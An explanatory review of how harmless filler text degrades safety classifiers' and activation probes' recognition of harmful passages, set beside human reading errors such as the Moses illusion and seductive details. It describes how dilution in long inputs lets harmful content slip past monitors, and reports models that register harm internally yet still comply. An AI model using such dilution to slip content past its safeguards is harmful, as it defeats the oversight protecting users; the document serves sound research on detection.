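# How distractor text degrades a language model's recognition of harmful intent

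## What it means to recognise harmful intent, and what distractor text is

Distractor text is harmless text that has no bearing on whether another part of the same document is harmful. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, depend on automatic checks to catch threats, abuse and requests for dangerous help. A check that catches a harmful sentence when it appears alone can miss the same sentence among a few thousand harmless words. People also overlook things in long documents, which raises the question of whether the two failures have anything in common.

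Suppose one neighbour writes to another, "Park in my space again and you will find your tyres flat in the morning." Almost anyone who read that sentence alone would call it a threat. Now suppose the same fifteen-word sentence appears halfway through a 3,000-word letter about bin collections, a blocked drain and the date of the summer party. The writer's purpose is the same, and the letter still contains a threat. But the threat is now only half of one per cent of the text, and a reader has to get through much more material on either side of it.

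The threatening sentence is the target passage, meaning the harmful words that a reader or a model should notice. The rest of the letter is distractor text, and when an experimenter adds such text on purpose it is filler. (Many papers call the target passage a needle and the filler a haystack.)

Surrounding text counts as distractor text only if it leaves the correct label unchanged. If the letter continued "that is what the last tenant wrote to me, and I'd like your advice", the sentence would no longer be a threat from the writer, and a reader would be right to let it pass. To keep their filler from changing the label, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, a study of automatic safety checks on long texts, took it from English Wikipedia and discarded every chunk that at least one of a set of such checks marked unsafe.

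### Harmful words and harmful purposes

Harmful content is wording that is itself abusive or dangerous, while harmful intent is a purpose that the reader has to infer. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, label the two separately and show that either can occur without the other. A user who asks a chatbot to draft a defamatory message about a coworker has harmful intent, even if the chatbot declines and no defamatory word appears. A user who asks for a summary of a public forum thread may have no harmful intent, but the summary can contain harassing material if the thread was full of it. A conversation can also have both, or neither, as when someone discusses harassment as a topic. A single safe-or-harmful label merges these cases, so it poorly serves a company that wants to keep abusive text out of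 its chats but doesn't mind people asking for it, or one that wants a log of who asked.

Harm also varies in how openly it is worded. The survey *Guardians and Offenders* (2025) contrasts explicit abuse, such as slurs, with implicit hostility that works through euphemism, sarcasm or knowledge the reader shares with the writer. The tyre sentence is implicit. It contains no rude words, and the reader must know that where a car is parked doesn't make its tyres go flat overnight. "I will slash your tyres" would be an explicit version. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) found that three small open models from the Llama-3, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral families detected explicit harm more easily, which they attributed to its clear word cues. About 87% of the hateful sentences in the hate speech collection they used were implicit.

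Sometimes the wording of a request can't show whether its intent is harmful. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that manufacturers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. A question about growing it may therefore come from a vaccine researcher or from someone building a weapon.

Human judges disagree about such cases surprisingly often. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) picked 1,275 difficult prompts and asked annotators to write down what each user wanted and then label the prompt. On prompts labelled by more than one person, agreement on safe versus harmful was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The new labels matched those of the original dataset only 72% of the time. Some apparent model errors are therefore disagreements about the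 label. This is less of a problem for experiments with distractor text than for most others, because researchers can compare a model's judgment of a passage surrounded by distractor text with its judgment of the same passage alone.

### From tokens to a decision

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token it computes an internal state, a long list of numbers, which it revises in a series of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between positions, and a second component then transforms the state at each position separately. When attention updates the state at one token, it draws on the tokens before it in unequal proportions. The share given to each of those tokens is its attention weight, and a function called softmax makes the shares add up to one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey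 of research on model internals, describes the internal state as a shared channel. Each component adds its output to what is already there, so something an early layer computed can persist to the end.

A language model turns its state at the last position into a score for every possible next token. Many safety checks are themselves language models that give their verdict as the next token, so the result depends on how the score for "unsafe" compares with the score for "safe". Information from fifteen words on page five has to reach that last position through attention, either directly or by way of other tokens. The indirect routes are one reason not to equate attention weight with influence. Barez and colleagues recount a long dispute over whether attention is enough to explain what a model does.

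Saying that a model "recognises" harm means that its output or internal state differs measurably and reliably between harmful and harmless text. Measurements of the output and the internal state can give different results.

### Three systems that can notice harm

A refusal is the main model's own decision not to carry out a request. Developers train models to refuse, and for a long time the choice was binary. According to OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* (2025), the company's earlier models either complied in full or declined, depending on how harmful the prompt appeared. When asked a technical question about setting off fireworks, its o3 model treated the prompt as benign and answered in full. OpenAI trained GPT-5 on the safety of its answers instead, and GPT-5 answered the same question with general guidance and referred the user to the manuals. Anyone who counts refusals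 has to decide how to score a partial answer, because it may come from a model that recognised the danger.

A safety classifier, also called a guard model or guardrail, is a separate model that labels a prompt or response as safe or unsafe. Anthropic runs such classifiers alongside its Fable 5 model. Under the arrangement it described in August 2026, a biology request that triggers the classifier goes to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology.

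An activation probe is a much smaller classifier that takes the main model's internal states as input. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind built probes because they considered refusal training alone not robust enough, and because using a second language model of comparable ability as the classifier could double the cost of every request. A probe adds almost nothing to that cost because the main model already computes the internal states. Their probe takes the state at each token from one middle layer, combines these states into a single score, and triggers a safeguard if the score exceeds a threshold.

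The classifier and the probe can miss harmful text for different reasons. A classifier processes the text separately, using its own attention, so it can miss a passage that the main model picks up. A probe uses only the main model's internal states, so it can't detect harm that isn't represented in them.

### Four points at which recognition can fail

Suppose the 3,000-word letter goes through one of these systems and nothing happens. There are at least four explanations.

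1. The passage gets little weight. The tyre sentence contributes so little to the final computation that the verdict would have been the same without it.
2. Its meaning is not worked out. The sentence has an effect, but as a remark about parking and tyres, perhaps a friendly warning about vandals in the street.
3. It is understood but not judged harmful. The system represents it as a threat and places it below the line, as an ordinary quarrel between neighbours.
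4. It is judged harmful and nothing follows. Somewhere inside the system the threat registers as harmful, and the output is what it would have been for a harmless letter.

The four items in the list are possible explanations for a miss, and more than one can apply to the same miss. They aren't necessarily stages that a model passes through in order.

An ordinary test, which compares a label with the right answer, can't distinguish misread meaning from misjudged harm. Ferrao and colleagues separated the two by having their classifier write out the user's intent before giving a label. Some misreadings flipped the label, but others left it correct, so a score based on labels alone would have counted them as successes. Working out intent is hard for small models even without filler. The intents that Llama-3.1-8B wrote for these prompts had an average similarity of 0.50 to the human versions,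 compared with 0.62 between one human's version and another's.

Harm is often misjudged because the rule defining it is incomplete. Berlin and Swanda note that most deployed category definitions are only a sentence or two long, so readers fill the gaps with their own prior understanding. They wrote a detailed rulebook for each category and asked three people and three language models to apply it. When judging whether a conversation showed an intent to commit non-violent crime, the people failed to reach a unanimous answer in about 301 of every 1,000 cases, and the models in 84. The people disagreed partly because annotators flagged alarming surface features, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without going through the rulebook's steps.

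There is direct evidence that a model can register harm in a request and still comply. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) that a model's internal state at the end of a harmful instruction it had accepted still tended to resemble its state at the end of one it had refused. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a probe on the sixteenth layer strongly identified certain prompts as harmful, yet changing a single later step of the computation was enough to turn a refusal into a harmful answer.

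### Counting misses and false alarms

Two numbers describe how well a classifier or probe does. Unsafe recall is the share of truly unsafe texts that it flags; the rest are misses. The false alarm rate is the share of safe texts that it wrongly flags. With invented counts for 1,000 letters:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Truly safe | 45 | 855 | 900 |

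Unsafe recall is 80/100, or 80%, and the false alarm rate is 45/900, or 5%. Suppose someone pads every letter with filler and the classifier then catches only 30 of the unsafe ones, with no change on the safe ones. Unsafe recall falls to 30%, but plain accuracy, the share of all letters labelled correctly, falls only from 93.5% to 88.5%. A reader who saw only the accuracy figure might think little had gone wrong.

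Neither number is informative without the other, since a classifier that flags everything has perfect recall. Developers choose a trade-off between the two. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Research on human observers uses a related pair of measures from signal detection theory, one for the ability to tell two things apart and the other for the readiness to say yes.

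Many papers report precision instead of the false alarm rate. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are unsafe, and it depends heavily on how common unsafe texts are. Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested Llama-3 on single comments from a collection in which about 11% were toxic, and got a recall of 98% with a precision of 28%. When they balanced the numbers of toxic and harmless comments, precision rose to 76%. The false alarm rate, calculated from their figures, was about 30% both times. Precision rose because there were fewer harmless comments to wrongly flag, not because the model was better at the task.

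### Dilution, length and competition

Filler can impair recognition in more than one way. Dilution is the fall in the target passage's share of the whole text as filler accumulates, from 1 to 0.005 in the case of the letter. A length effect is a change in performance caused by the amount of text itself, whatever the passage's share. For example, a model trained only on short texts might do badly on any long text, even one that was threatening throughout.

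Adding filler both lengthens a text and dilutes it, lowering the share that is harmful, so an experiment that only adds filler can't show which change degrades recognition. Ghorbanpour and Fraser kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, but this still made the prompts longer. Chen and colleagues added a control for length. They surrounded an unsafe passage with Wikipedia filler in one set of texts, and in the other they repeated the passage until it reached the same length, which avoided dilution. Recall fell in both sets, but much further in the first, and they concluded that dilution was the main cause. The control is good but imperfect, because repeating the passage also gives the classifier more chances to catch it.

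Competition from a salient but irrelevant part of the text is a separate effect. Salience is how strongly one part of a text draws attention compared with the parts around it. The letter might include a notice in capitals about a missing dog and a large reward. To test the notice's effect, an experimenter would compare two letters of equal length, with the tyre sentence in the same place, but replace the notice with a dull paragraph in one of them. The tyre sentence makes up the same share of both letters, so any difference in recall has to come from the notice. Chen and colleagues built pairs of texts in nearly this way, choosing filler at random for one and for its similarity to the unsafe passage for the other, though similarity of topic isn't quite the same as salience.

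### When a model's failure is like a person's

A tired reader and a safety classifier may both miss the tyre sentence, but that alone is weak evidence that they miss it for the same reason. The reader may have skipped page five, which a standard language model cannot do because it computes a state for every token. The model's nearest equivalent to skipping is a very small attention weight. The reader may instead have seen the sentence without thinking it through. According to a theory psychologists call good-enough processing, people often interpret a sentence only as fully as the task seems to need.

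A real analogy between people and models requires more than matching errors. Shortening the letter, moving the sentence to the top or adding an instruction to look out for threats should help or hurt people and models alike, by roughly comparable amounts. Changes that make no difference to people should make none to models. Both should also fail at the same one of the four points. If people mostly fail to work out the meaning while classifiers mostly give the passage too little weight, they make the same errors for different reasons.

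Finding where recognition fails requires evidence about the model's internal processing. Barez and colleagues distinguish behavioural evidence, which compares a model's inputs with its outputs, from mechanistic evidence about how the model computes those outputs. They caution that a successful probe shows only that information is present in a model's internal state. Showing that the model uses that information requires an intervention, in which researchers alter that part of the state and check whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

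The analogy between reader and model might still hold, but only in part. Both could be spreading a limited resource over too much text, time and effort for the reader and attention weight for the model, but a remedy for one might not help the other. For example, more time helps a hurried reader but not a classifier that gives its verdict in a single pass.

The evidence will be better controlled for models than for human readers, because a researcher can change one attention weight inside a model and run the same letter again. A person's first reading of a letter can't be repeated, so studies of human readers usually have to compare different people, or the same people on different texts.

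## How people overlook a wrong word in the Moses question

People can overlook a wrong word even when very little text surrounds it. When psychologists ask "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", most people answer "two". In the Bible, Noah takes the animals on the Ark, and people who know this still say "two". Psychologists call this error the Moses illusion.

The question is twelve words long, so neither length nor dilution can explain why people miss the wrong name. The other eleven words tell a familiar story, and people overlook a name that doesn't belong in it. Those words aren't strictly distractor text, because they are what makes "Moses" wrong.

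In the first experiments, run in 1981, Erickson and Mattson warned participants that some questions might be unanswerable, then included four distorted questions, each with one wrong term swapped in (Speckmann and Unkelbach, *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, 2020). Participants answered 52.3% of these as if nothing were wrong, although they had the relevant knowledge. In a second study the name came first, as in "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark", and participants had to say whether the sentence was true or false. The error rate fell to 26.5%, but because both the position of the name and the task had changed, it is hard to know which change helped. When Erickson and Mattson tried other names, more people missed the error the closer the name was in meaning to the right one, and with "Nixon" the illusion disappeared.

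People also overlook wrong words in questions that aren't about the Bible. In *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions*, Shafto and MacKay (2000) asked people what famous line Louis Armstrong spoke when he first set foot on the moon. People usually accepted the question as valid, even though they knew that Louis Armstrong was a jazz musician.

### Courtesy and laziness

Perhaps people notice that "Moses" is wrong but are too polite to mention it. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people expect communication to be cooperative, so someone who hears a question assumes it has an answer. A participant might assume the name is a slip and answer the question the experimenter presumably meant.

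In 1991, Reder and Kusbit tested whether people notice the wrong name but let it pass. They told some participants to answer literally, which meant saying "can't say" to a distorted question, and others to ignore small errors and answer the gist. If people normally notice the error and let it pass, answering the gist should be harder because it takes an extra step. Kamas, Reder and Ayers report in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (1996) that participants who answered the gist were instead faster and made fewer errors.

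Speckmann and Unkelbach weren't fully satisfied with this test because it relies on participants remembering and following their instructions, so they put the right answer on the screen. Each of their 40 questions, half of them distorted, came with four options. For the Ark question, these were "two", a wrong number, "can't say" and "don't know". In the first experiment, 98 students gave the illusory answer to an average of 9.74 of the 20 distorted questions and chose "can't say" for 7.88. They chose "can't say" for only 2.12 of the 20 sound questions, so they evidently understood what the option was for.

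Some of those students may not have known who built the Ark. The second experiment, with 200 online participants, therefore ended with a direct question about each fact, such as which biblical figure took the animals aboard. Participants answered 73.2% of these correctly. When Speckmann and Unkelbach counted only the facts that a participant had shown they knew, the illusion rate was 52%, compared with 54% overall, so ignorance explains almost none of the illusion.

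The other two experiments tested whether people missed the wrong word because they weren't trying. One group of students received a flat payment, and two other groups also gained 15 or 30 cents for each correct answer and lost the same amount for each wrong one. Answering "don't know" cost nothing. At the higher rate, a perfect score was worth an extra €12. The table gives the average number of illusory answers to 20 distorted questions.

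| | No incentive | 15 cents | 30 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 3 | 9.58 | 8.93 | 8.05 |
| Experiment 4 | 8.24 | 7.49 | 7.49 |

The trend was statistically significant in the third experiment and in the two combined, but not in the fourth alone. Even if the trend is real, it is tiny, about one fewer illusory answer out of 20. The money also didn't produce significantly more correct answers. Participants who stood to lose money skipped more questions, which suggests they became more cautious rather than more perceptive.

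The payments also count against the politeness explanation. A participant who noticed "Moses" and said "two" to be helpful would have lost up to 30 cents each time, and hundreds of students are unlikely to have done this for seven or eight questions each. With 914 participants across the four experiments, the illusion is not in doubt, but its exact size is less certain. People tend to avoid options like "none of the above" in multiple-choice tests, and participants may have avoided "can't say" for the same reason. Reder and Kusbit's participants, who had no list of options, fell for 32% to 35% of distorted questions, compared with 49% in Speckmann and Unkelbach's first experiment.

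### Partial matching

Partial matching, an explanation Reder and Cleeremans set out in 1990, fits these results best. A question rarely has the same wording as the memory needed to answer it, so people accept a memory that overlaps enough with the question, without checking every term. "Animals", "each kind" and "Ark" all point to the story of the Flood, and the answer stored with that story is "two".

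Kamas and colleagues describe a mechanism that could produce this, in which memory is a network of connected concepts. Reading a word activates its concept, and the activation spreads to related concepts. If enough activation reaches the Ark story, the person answers from it. Moses has many connections to that story because he and Noah are both old bearded men from the Bible with a famous episode involving water, while Nixon has none. Total activation is also limited, so "Nixon" uses up some that would otherwise have gone to the Ark story, and the match fails.

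Reder and Kusbit also tested whether people miss the wrong name at an earlier stage, either because they don't really read the word "Moses" or because they don't bring the right fact to mind. When timed word by word, participants spent, if anything, longer on the wrong word when they missed the error than when they caught it. Studying the facts beforehand made their answers faster and more accurate but didn't help them catch distortions. So people read the word and can recall the fact, but they go wrong in comparing the two.

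Kamas and colleagues tried several ways to make people better at the comparison. Improvement is hard to measure because a suspicious person catches more distorted questions but also rejects more sound ones. Bredart and Modolo found in 1988 that people reject the claim more often when it begins "It was Moses who", but they had no matching sentences about Noah, so their participants may have become more willing to reject anything phrased that way. Kamas and colleagues therefore used signal detection theory to measure sensitivity to distortions (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) separately from bias towards calling any question distorted. Each cell below gives the result without the change and then with it.

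| Change | Distorted questions caught | Sound questions rejected | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants only look for distortions and don't answer | 40% → 62% | 5% → 11% | 0.792 → 0.827 |
| The critical name is in capitals | 48% → 62% | 4% → 9% | 0.791 → 0.831 |
| An earlier question brings out what is distinctive about the name | 47% → 59% | 4% → 3% | 0.792 → 0.836 |

Across two versions of that experiment, participants answered 34% of the questions containing a wrong name as if they were sound. Printing the wrong name in capitals, which is about as strong a hint as an experimenter can give without pointing at the word, only lowered this to 25%.

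A much subtler cue was to ask some participants "What sea did Moses part?" before the Ark question. The sea has nothing to do with how many animals there were, but these participants caught more distortions without rejecting more sound questions. Asking about something Moses and Noah have in common, such as which religions study the story, made no difference. Kamas and colleagues concluded that people compare features of the concepts rather than whole words. Capitals make everything about Moses more salient, including what he shares with Noah, whereas the question about the sea brings out a feature that Noah lacks.

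Their statistics support this less firmly than their conclusion suggests. The gain in sensitivity was nearly the same in all three experiments. It was not statistically significant in the first, but that experiment compared different groups of people, which makes a small difference harder to detect. The errors people made by rejecting sound questions are firmer evidence, because only the question about the sea did not increase them.

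The words around an error can also make it harder to see. Barton and Sanford (1993) asked people "When an airplane crashes, where should the survivors be buried?" As Kamas and colleagues describe the result, extra information made people worse at spotting the problem only when that information was relevant to the answer. This is a reason for caution in comparing the Moses illusion with a threat hidden in a letter about bin collections, because the rest of the letter has nothing to do with the threat.

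Missing an error can also affect people's later answers. In an unpublished experiment from the same laboratory, participants were then asked directly about the facts, such as who took the animals on the Ark. They gave the wrong term, in this case "Moses", 13.8% of the time if they had seen the distorted question and 2.7% of the time if they had seen the correct version.

### Good-enough processing and misparsing

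Partial matching is one example of good-enough processing. Acuña-Fariña (2022), in *Parsers and Grammars*, credits Fernanda Ferreira with developing this theory, which holds that people often use quick shortcuts instead of a full grammatical analysis, so their interpretation may be incomplete or wrong. He compares it to driving, which requires a rough idea of where the car in front is but not its exact shape. Leivada, Mitrofanova and Westergaard (2021), in *Bilinguals are better than monolinguals in detecting manipulative discourse*, apply the theory to the Moses illusion, explaining that people settle for a good-enough representation of the question and give the automatic answer.

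The best-known evidence for good-enough processing comes from a different kind of error. In the sentence "While Anna bathed the baby played in the crib," most readers first take "the baby" to be what Anna bathed. Then they reach "played", which needs a subject, and only "the baby" can fill that role. Linguists call this a garden-path sentence because readers first give it a structure that turns out to be wrong. The correct reading is that Anna bathed herself while the baby played. But many readers only partly revise their first reading and come away believing both that the baby played and that Anna bathed it, even though the grammar doesn't allow "the baby" to be both the subject of "played" and the object of "bathed".

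Readers misparse the sentence about Anna, meaning that they assign it the wrong grammatical structure. A reader can parse the Moses question perfectly and still answer "two". Readers correctly understand that Moses is supposed to have taken the animals, and their mistake is to accept it. The sentence about Anna also contains everything needed to reinterpret it, and the word "played" signals that something has gone wrong. The Moses question has no such signal, and readers have to supply the correction from memory.

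Researchers disagree about how far good-enough processing extends. Acuña-Fariña accepts that people use shortcuts but argues that these explain less than their advocates suppose, citing abundant evidence that people also follow complex grammatical rules very precisely. If people process a sentence only as fully as the task seems to need, they should process it more fully when the task demands more. Asami and Sugawara (2024), in *What Makes Language Models Good-enough?*, note that misreadings are indeed less common in tasks like proofreading. Yet the Moses illusion barely shrank when Speckmann and Unkelbach told participants that some questions were unanswerable, reminded them with every set of options and fined them for mistakes. They concluded that people do rely on partial matching, but not to save effort. On their account, the question contains enough matching material to cross a threshold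 for answering, however hard the person is trying.

### Do language models make the same errors?

Early language models fell for Moses-type questions. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) reports a test with questions such as who designed the Sagrada Família church in Madrid (it is in Barcelona). One version of GPT-3, davinci-003, gave the intuitive answer 72% of the time, though later models did far better. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) notes that early or smaller models often answered "two" to the Moses question itself, and attributes this to matching the question to a learned pattern without checking the facts. The Moses question is now a poor test because psychologists have written about it for over forty years, and a model may have learned the right answer from their discussions.

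A model can give the same wrong answer as people without imitating them well. In *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?*, Zhang, Gibson and Davis (2023) tested BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and GPT-3 on three other illusions. One was the sentence "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sounds fine until one tries to say what it means. The researchers measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to a word in its context, and perplexity, which combines surprisal over a whole sentence. A model that shared the illusion would give such a sentence a lower score than a plainly unacceptable one. None of the four did so consistently across the three illusions. With one type of sentence, in which "ever" appears where English grammar doesn't allow it, the models even showed the illusion in variants that don't fool people.

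In a closer comparison from 2024, Asami and Sugawara had 304 native English speakers read sentences such as "The ball kicked the boy", either alone or joined to one or two unrelated clauses, and then answer a yes-or-no question about who did what. Accuracy fell from 92.8% with no extra clause to 86.2% with one and 80.9% with two. They gave the same material to 24 versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018, with different numbers of layers and attention heads (the units that compute attention in parallel within a layer). One version matched people's answers best, at 74.3%, and its accuracy also fell as clauses were added, from 74.1% to 65.1%.

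The performance of people and the model declined in a similar way, but they made quite different mistakes. When the correct answer was "no" and the verb involved three participants, as "gave" does, people were right 66.0% of the time and the model 7.0%. Extra training on 800 similar examples raised the model's overall match with people to 84.3%, which suggests that much of the mismatch came from gaps in its training.

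All these models are obsolete, and more recent research has mostly moved from trick questions to false presuppositions in general, which are mistaken assumptions built into a question. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026), Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi tested several widely used models on such questions about health, science and general knowledge. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, were only 2 to 11% more accurate than other models and failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of the false presuppositions. Their results still depended on how strongly the user expressed the assumption. Extra reasoning seems to have helped models only modestly, as money did with students. The comparison is loose, though, because a model may fail to challenge a false assumption because it lacks the relevant information or because its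 training has made it too agreeable.

A common way to make a model more suspicious of a question is to have it list the question's assumptions and check each one. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) finds that this makes models worse at ordinary questions, because the fact-checking step rejects assumptions that it can't prove. Kamas and colleagues saw the same trade-off in people, who began to reject sound questions when the names were in capitals.

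To show that a model has made a Moses-type error, researchers need to rule out ignorance, as Speckmann and Unkelbach did with their follow-up questions. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) do this by rewording the question without adding information. If any rewording gets the right answer, they call the original mistake a semantic illusion, a term they take from the Moses case. If none does, and the model never expresses uncertainty, they call it a confabulation. By this test, 62% to 64% of the wrong answers that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B gave to trivia questions were semantic illusions.

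That figure probably overstates how much the models knew. A mistake counts as an illusion if the model answers even one rewording of the question correctly, so the figure will include a few lucky guesses. For the typical question of this kind, the models answered only 13% to 17% of the 30 rewordings correctly. The trivia questions also contained no planted errors. Still, the result shows that these two small models often fail to give an answer that they can give when the question is worded differently.

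Researchers can also look for the missing knowledge inside a model while it is making the mistake, which they can't do as directly with a person. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tests Minerva-7B on 25 facts, each paired with a falsehood that the prompts assert in five different ways. The model made 29 errors that the method could examine, and in 25 of them the true answer was readable in its internal states even as its output stated the falsehood. The sample is small, and several of the errors may concern the same fact. The model also may not have been using the answer that was readable, and the same caution applies to models that register harm without refusing. Still, the result resembles the human one. Someone who says "two" and minutes later names Noah knew the right name all along, but didn't use it because the rest of the question fitted a story they already knew.

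## How digressions and filler affect what readers understand

Teachers and textbook authors often liven up a dull passage with an anecdote or a striking fact. Psychologists call these seductive details if they are interesting but irrelevant to what the reader has to learn. They are more like the filler in a long letter than the words around "Moses" are, because the main point doesn't depend on them. But experiments on seductive details measure how well students learn a topic, not how well they spot a threat.

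### Seductive details

In 1989 Garner and colleagues had people read a passage and then list "just the really important information". Tislar and Steelman (2021), in *Inconsistent seduction*, report that 93% of those who read the plain version gave all the main ideas, compared with 43% of those whose version included seductive details. The second group tended to mix the details in with the main ideas. The version with seductive details was also nearly 40% longer, so its readers may have forgotten more because they had more to read. Some may also have remembered the main ideas without realising which ideas were important, since nobody had told them what they were supposed to learn.

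Later studies found much smaller effects. Researchers usually test retention (how much readers can recall) and transfer (whether they can use what they read to answer new questions), and express the gap between groups in standard deviations. In 2012 Rey combined 39 studies and found an average loss of 0.30 for retention and 0.48 for transfer. By Rey's count, however, only 11 studies clearly supported the effect, while 13 had mixed results and 15 did not support it. In 2020 Sundararajan and Adesope combined 58 papers and found a loss of 0.37 in studies that tested only retention. A loss of that size would put the average reader of the livelier version at about the 36th percentile of people who read the plain one. Six results from studies that tested only transfer favored the livelier version, though not significantly.

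Tislar and Steelman tried to remove the confounds by comparing interesting and dull additions of matched length and reading difficulty. They gave 132 undergraduates a 987-word lesson on plate tectonics, either alone or with about 460 words of one kind of addition, so the lesson made up about 68% of either longer text. Half the students also had a printed list of learning objectives. Among these students, those who read the interesting additions averaged 8.78 out of 10 on the main content, compared with 9.60 for those who read the dull additions and 9.44 for those who read the lesson alone. Among students without the list, the additions made no significant difference.

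This comparison is much like swapping the notice about a missing dog for a dull paragraph. It suggests that salient filler can do harm when dull filler of the same length does not. The evidence is weak, though, because each group had only about 20 students, most of whom scored close to full marks, and Tislar and Steelman had expected the objectives to shrink the effect, not reveal it.

### Diversion and disruption

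Harp and Mayer proposed in 1998 that seductive details could impair understanding through diversion or disruption. In diversion, readers build their understanding around the digression instead of the main topic. In disruption, they try to fit the digression into the main account, fail, and lose track of how its ideas connect. They also listed distraction, in which the digression draws attention away from the main text, but a digression has to attract some attention before it can divert or disrupt readers.

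Kienitz, Krebs and Eitel (2023), in *Seductive details hamper learning even when they do not disrupt*, tried to prevent one process at a time. Nearly 250 people had six and a half minutes to study a 537-word explanation of how lightning forms. Three of the four groups also saw five colour photographs with captions about what lightning does when it strikes. One of these groups read beforehand that the photographs were irrelevant and would not come up in the test, which should prevent diversion. Another read that the photographs dealt with a different topic and was told to treat them separately from the text, which should prevent disruption. Both of these groups saw a red frame around the main text.

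| | Recall (out of 9) | Share of study time spent on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No photographs | 2.56 | – |
| Photographs, irrelevance prompt | 2.48 | 17% |
| Photographs, separation prompt | 2.09 | 33% |
| Photographs, no prompt | 1.77 | 22% |

People who knew the photographs were irrelevant recalled about as much as people who never saw them. The separation prompt brought no significant improvement, and Kienitz and colleagues concluded that diversion rather than disruption causes the effect.

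Kienitz and colleagues make a better case for diversion than against disruption. The group with the separation prompt recalled more than the group with no prompt, and the test comparing them had a statistical power of only 0.37, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. The study times also fit poorly with the diversion account. People with the separation prompt spent the largest share of their time on the photographs, so they should have recalled the least if time spent on the wrong material were the whole explanation. However, these times are the participants' own estimates and may be inaccurate. The photographs also had no significant effect on transfer, which the researchers measured with a rather unreliable test.

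### Marking the digressions

Wesenberg, Krieglstein and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the seductive details effect by topic and irrelevance signals*, used written digressions, which are harder to tell apart from the main text than photographs are. They gave 195 students a 461-word text on how coral reefs form. For three of the four groups, the text also included five paragraphs about the uses of coral, for example in medicine. One of these groups saw the paragraphs unmarked. The second saw them in grey boxes and read beforehand that the boxes were independent of the rest of the text. The third saw the same boxes and also read that they were irrelevant and would not come up in the test.

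| | No digressions | Unmarked | Marked off-topic | Marked off-topic and irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention (out of 31) | 14.99 | 12.81 | 14.95 | 13.90 |
| Transfer (out of 6) | 2.90 | 1.82 | 2.96 | 2.40 |
| Interest in the text (8 to 56) | 37.86 | 42.49 | 41.67 | 41.72 |
| Seconds on the page | 160 | 251 | 235 | 223 |
| Share of digressions read | – | – | 86% | 69% |

The unmarked digressions cut transfer scores by more than a third, and marking them as off-topic fully restored the scores. Retention followed the same pattern, but the differences weren't statistically significant. Students in the off-topic group estimated that they still read about 86% of the boxes, so the marking can't have worked mainly by getting them to skip the digressions. It seems to have helped them keep the two topics apart. That could prevent diversion, disruption or both, but the experiment doesn't show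 which.

Also calling the boxes irrelevant brought no further benefit. Transfer scores fell, though the drop was just short of statistical significance. Wesenberg and colleagues suggest that their participants, recruited through a website for paid research, suspected a trick and worried about whether the boxes really were irrelevant.

Telling people that the digressions were a separate topic made little difference in the lightning study but a large difference in the coral study. Wesenberg and colleagues suggest that a photograph with a caption may already signal a change of topic, so a prompt adds little. That is plausible, but both results look less secure because the lightning study found effects only in recall and the coral study only in transfer. The coral study is also the first to find that marking a digression as off-topic is enough to help, and Wesenberg and colleagues call for a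 replication before anyone relies on this finding.

Highlighting the important parts has generally worked less well than marking the unimportant ones. In earlier studies that Wesenberg and colleagues review, neither printing keywords in bold or italics nor numbering the key steps significantly reduced the damage. Capital letters helped people notice "Moses" only slightly. General statements of what to learn didn't reliably help either, but in a 2019 study by McCrudden, students recalled more of the main ideas when they read with specific questions in mind. For the neighbour's letter, the equivalent would be asking a reader whether the writer threatens anyone, instead of asking them to read carefully.

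Marking digressions requires someone to know in advance which parts are digressions. A textbook author knows this, but someone checking a stranger's letter for threats doesn't, and a writer who wants to hide a threat has no reason to mark the filler.

### Distracting words inside a passage

Other experimenters have put the distraction inside the sentences. Connelly, Hasher and Zacks (1991), in *Age and Reading*, had 24 younger adults (average age 19) and 24 older adults (average age 69) read aloud stories of about 125 words, printed in italics. Every four or five words, a distracting word or phrase in ordinary type interrupted the story, and the readers were told to ignore it. The interruptions slowed both groups, but the older readers far more.

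All the distracting words in that experiment were related to the story. In a second experiment, with 64 new participants, Connelly and colleagues compared related words with unrelated words and strings of x's. Even the x's slowed both younger and older readers, and real words slowed them more. Older readers were slowed more by related words than by unrelated ones, while younger readers took about as long with either.

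Only the related words lowered comprehension, although the unrelated words interrupted the story every few words and slowed readers down. Younger readers correctly answered an average of 3.07 of the four questions on each story with related words, compared with 3.55 with unrelated words and 3.36 with no distraction. Older readers averaged 2.46, 3.14 and 3.09.

Related words probably interfere more with reading because they are harder to dismiss. In a letter about parking, a stray "garage" is easier to mistake for part of the message than a stray "violin". Connelly and colleagues explain the age difference with Hasher and Zacks's 1988 theory that people suppress thoughts irrelevant to their task and get worse at it as they age. An older reader may already be thinking of things connected with the story, so a related word fits those thoughts, or the word may draw more of their attention.

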